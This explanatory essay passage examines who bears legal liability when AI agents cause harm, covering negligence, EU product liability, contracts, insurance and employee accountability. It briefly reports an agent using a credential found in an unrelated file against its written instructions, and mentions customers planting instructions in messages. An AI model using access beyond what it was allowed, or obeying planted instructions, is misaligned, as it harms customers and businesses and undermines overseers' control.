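A customer harmed by an agent could find it hard to prove negligence if the company had tested the agent thoroughly, limited its permissions and responded quickly. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for such cases if reasonable care can't remove the risk to others. The main alternative is strict liability, which courts apply to activities such as blasting with explosives. The company would pay for the harm however careful it had been. This would protect the customer better, but the company's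 precautions would do less to reduce its liability.

In practice, juries may narrow the gap. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards. Each publicised failure makes that conclusion easier to reach. After the PocketOS incident, a company would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent using a credential it found in an unrelated file.

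US Federal Trade Commission head Andrew Ferguson has also rejected the idea that agents act independently. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he objected in September to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and said audit trails had later shown that supposedly runaway systems were doing what people had told them to do. The PocketOS agent doesn't fit that description because it broke its written instructions, but Brinsa points out that it never exceeded the access it had. Ferguson's remarks aren't law, but they suggest how the agency would approach a company that blamed its agent.

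### What the EU's product liability rules leave out

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and it explicitly covers software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a company refuses or if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

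The directive covers only certain kinds of loss:

| Harm | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A health agent sets a wrong insulin dose and injures a patient | Yes |
| An agent deletes someone's family photographs | Yes, because the data is private |
| A coding agent deletes a company's booking records | No, because the data is for professional use |
| A refund agent pays the wrong person | No, because the loss is purely financial |
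| A screening agent discriminates against an applicant | No |

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company can't use it to recover its own losses from a supplier. A company that develops software for its own use can count as the manufacturer, so the payments company might be the defendant if an agent it built injured someone.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people who had to prove fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose information about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A rejected applicant or a customer with a purely financial loss has to rely on contract law, discrimination law, data protection law or each country's ordinary liability rules.

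In the refund case, if the agent's confirmation emails sent other customers' names and orders to 400 strangers, the customers whose data was disclosed could claim compensation under the GDPR for any harm they suffered. The payments company would be the obvious defendant. A cloud supplier that processes data on the company's behalf is liable only if it broke its own duties under the regulation or departed from the company's instructions.

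### What suppliers promise in their contracts

The payments company's contracts mostly determine whether it can pass on any of its loss. Amazon's and Google's standard cloud agreements have for years limited liability to roughly what the customer paid in the 12 months before the problem, and Amazon counts only payments for the service that caused it. Both exclude lost profits. Amazon's terms for AI services also make customers responsible for decisions and actions based on their use of those services.

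Suppose the company recovers the money from 250 of the 400 recipients but not from the other 150. It loses 150 × €120 = €18,000, and the clean-up takes another €8,000 worth of staff time. If the platform provider was entirely to blame but the company had paid only €5,000 for the service at fault, the contract would limit the company's claim to €5,000 of the €26,000 total.

Both providers also offer an indemnity for some of their AI models, which is a promise to cover a customer's losses from claims that the output infringes copyright or other intellectual property. This does not help a company whose agent has paid the wrong people. Amazon's standard agreement also requires the customer to protect Amazon against claims that arise from a dispute between the customer and its own users.

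Large customers can negotiate better terms. Chang observes that Workday already negotiates indemnities with its business customers, so the two sides can divide the cost of a discrimination claim. The limits in these contracts don't bind outsiders who have a direct claim against the supplier, such as a job applicant who sues it for discrimination.

The cause of the 400 payments would make a large difference to the company's claim:

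| Cause | Who could have prevented it most easily | Claim against a supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| The company's instructions told the agent to use the first matching name | The company | None |
| The gateway failed to enforce a correct policy that was switched on | The platform provider | Possibly, up to the contract's limit |
| A new model version handled duplicate names differently | The supplier that changed it, or the company if it could have kept the old version | Difficult, unless the contract promised notice or a fixed version |
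| A customer planted instructions in a message | The company, and partly the suppliers | Difficult; the attacker owes the money but may be impossible to find |

The company has to prove which row applies, and it can do so only if enough evidence survives.

### What insurers exclude

Insurance might cover part of the loss, but insurers have become wary of AI. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were asking American regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at the time. Many American insurers use standard forms from Verisk, and since January 2026 they have been able to use its wording to exclude claims related to generative AI from general liability policies.

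These exclusions are optional, so a company has to check whether its own policy has one. Many policies wouldn't cover the refunds even without an exclusion. General liability insurance mainly covers injuries and damage to property. Crime insurance usually requires a dishonest act, and here the agent only chose the wrong names. Professional liability insurance may cover customers' claims against the company, but it often doesn't cover money the company itself sent to the wrong account.

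Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI that performs worse than promised. Munich Re has offered this since 2018, and insurers at Lloyd's of London joined the market in 2025. Before buying such a policy, the payments company should ask whether 400 small errors with one cause would count as a single event. If each refund counted as a separate event with a €1,000 excess (the part of a loss the policyholder bears), the insurer would pay nothing.

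### Should the deployer or its suppliers bear the loss?

Existing law mostly leaves the cost with the deployer, and there is a good argument for that. The payments company chose to let software send money, decided which tools the agent could use, set the €200 limit and saved on wages. It also knew that two customers can share a surname, which no model developer could be expected to check on its behalf. A company that bears the loss has a reason to add the missing policy, and it might not do so if it could recover the loss from a supplier. Customers benefit too, because they can claim from the company they dealt with without finding out which model it used.

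Suppliers, however, control things that a deployer can't inspect or change. One update from a model developer can change how thousands of companies' agents behave. The developer can also test a fix once for all of them and spread the cost across its customers. Platform providers choose the defaults, and a customer may not notice a dangerous one, as happened to PocketOS with its Railway token. Harm can also result from several parties' decisions together. Brinsa describes an agent that discloses private information while handling a complaint. The user wanted a draft reply, the deployer had connected the agent to customer records and email, and the developer had set it to send messages without asking.

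Suppliers can reply that a general-purpose tool has too many uses for its maker to answer for all of them. Ferguson took a similar view in 2024, when he opposed a case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake reviews. He argued that a supplier should be liable for such misuse only if it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to break the law. But he supported a case brought the same day against DoNotPay for misleading consumers about what its AI could do. A supplier that advertises its gateway as a guarantee against wrong payments would have weaker grounds to object if a customer held it to that claim.

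Chang disputes the argument that liability would cripple software suppliers, pointing out that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced it for decades and still exist. The comparison is fair for a company that sells screening decisions, but weaker for the developer of a general model, who may not know that a customer uses the model for hiring.

The case for sharing the loss is strongest when the supplier's own component fails. If Amazon's gateway allows a payment that a correctly written and active policy forbids, the payments company has done what it could, and only Amazon can fix the fault. Yet if Amazon's liability is limited to one year's fees, it bears little of the loss. Companies with enough bargaining power could ask for a higher limit for such failures, while accepting responsibility for their own instructions and permissions. They should still refund their own customers before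 disputing the loss with the supplier.

### Should a named employee answer?

Neither arrangement settles who among the company's own staff is responsible for the agent. Without a named person, the support team may assume that IT is watching the agent, while IT assumes that finance is. A named sponsor has a personal reason to ask awkward questions before launch and to read the complaints afterwards. British financial regulation applies this idea to banks, which must name senior managers for their main areas of responsibility. Regulators can penalise a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach, but managers aren't automatically at fault for every breach.

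The company may assign responsibility to someone who had no real power to prevent the harm. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly take the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

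One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it, and operators took this to mean that it was shut. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes. Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft that automation normally controlled, and much of the coverage focused on their errors. Elish argued that blaming the operators for their mistakes drew attention away from the design and training that had made those mistakes likely.

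An agent's sponsor can be in a similar position, because a sponsor can read only a small sample of tasks, and daily totals may look normal if the amounts are right and only the recipients are wrong. Employees who use the agent are even more exposed to blame. If it works with Marta's permissions, the payment records may list refunds she never saw under her name. Amazon called the Kiro outage "user error", which also directs attention to one engineer and away from the review rules that the company later tightened.

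Elish's argument is a good reason not to blame whoever is nearest to the failure, but someone may still be responsible. The company can ask what each person knew, what they could change and whether they had time to act. If 30 customers complained about missing refunds in the first week and the sponsor ignored them, the sponsor should be held responsible for the payments that followed. If the sponsor had asked for a policy on recipients and a director refused to delay the launch, the director should be held responsible. A manager who inherited the agent the day before, when a colleague left, should not be blamed.

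Sponsors can also be held accountable for a mistake without having to pay for it. Employment law in many countries restricts an employer's right to recover the cost of ordinary errors from staff, and few sponsors could afford €26,000. The company can reasonably expect sponsors to explain and correct the mistake, and can discipline them in serious cases. In return, it should give them the authority to stop the agent, time during working hours to supervise it, and the right to refuse the role in writing if they get neither.
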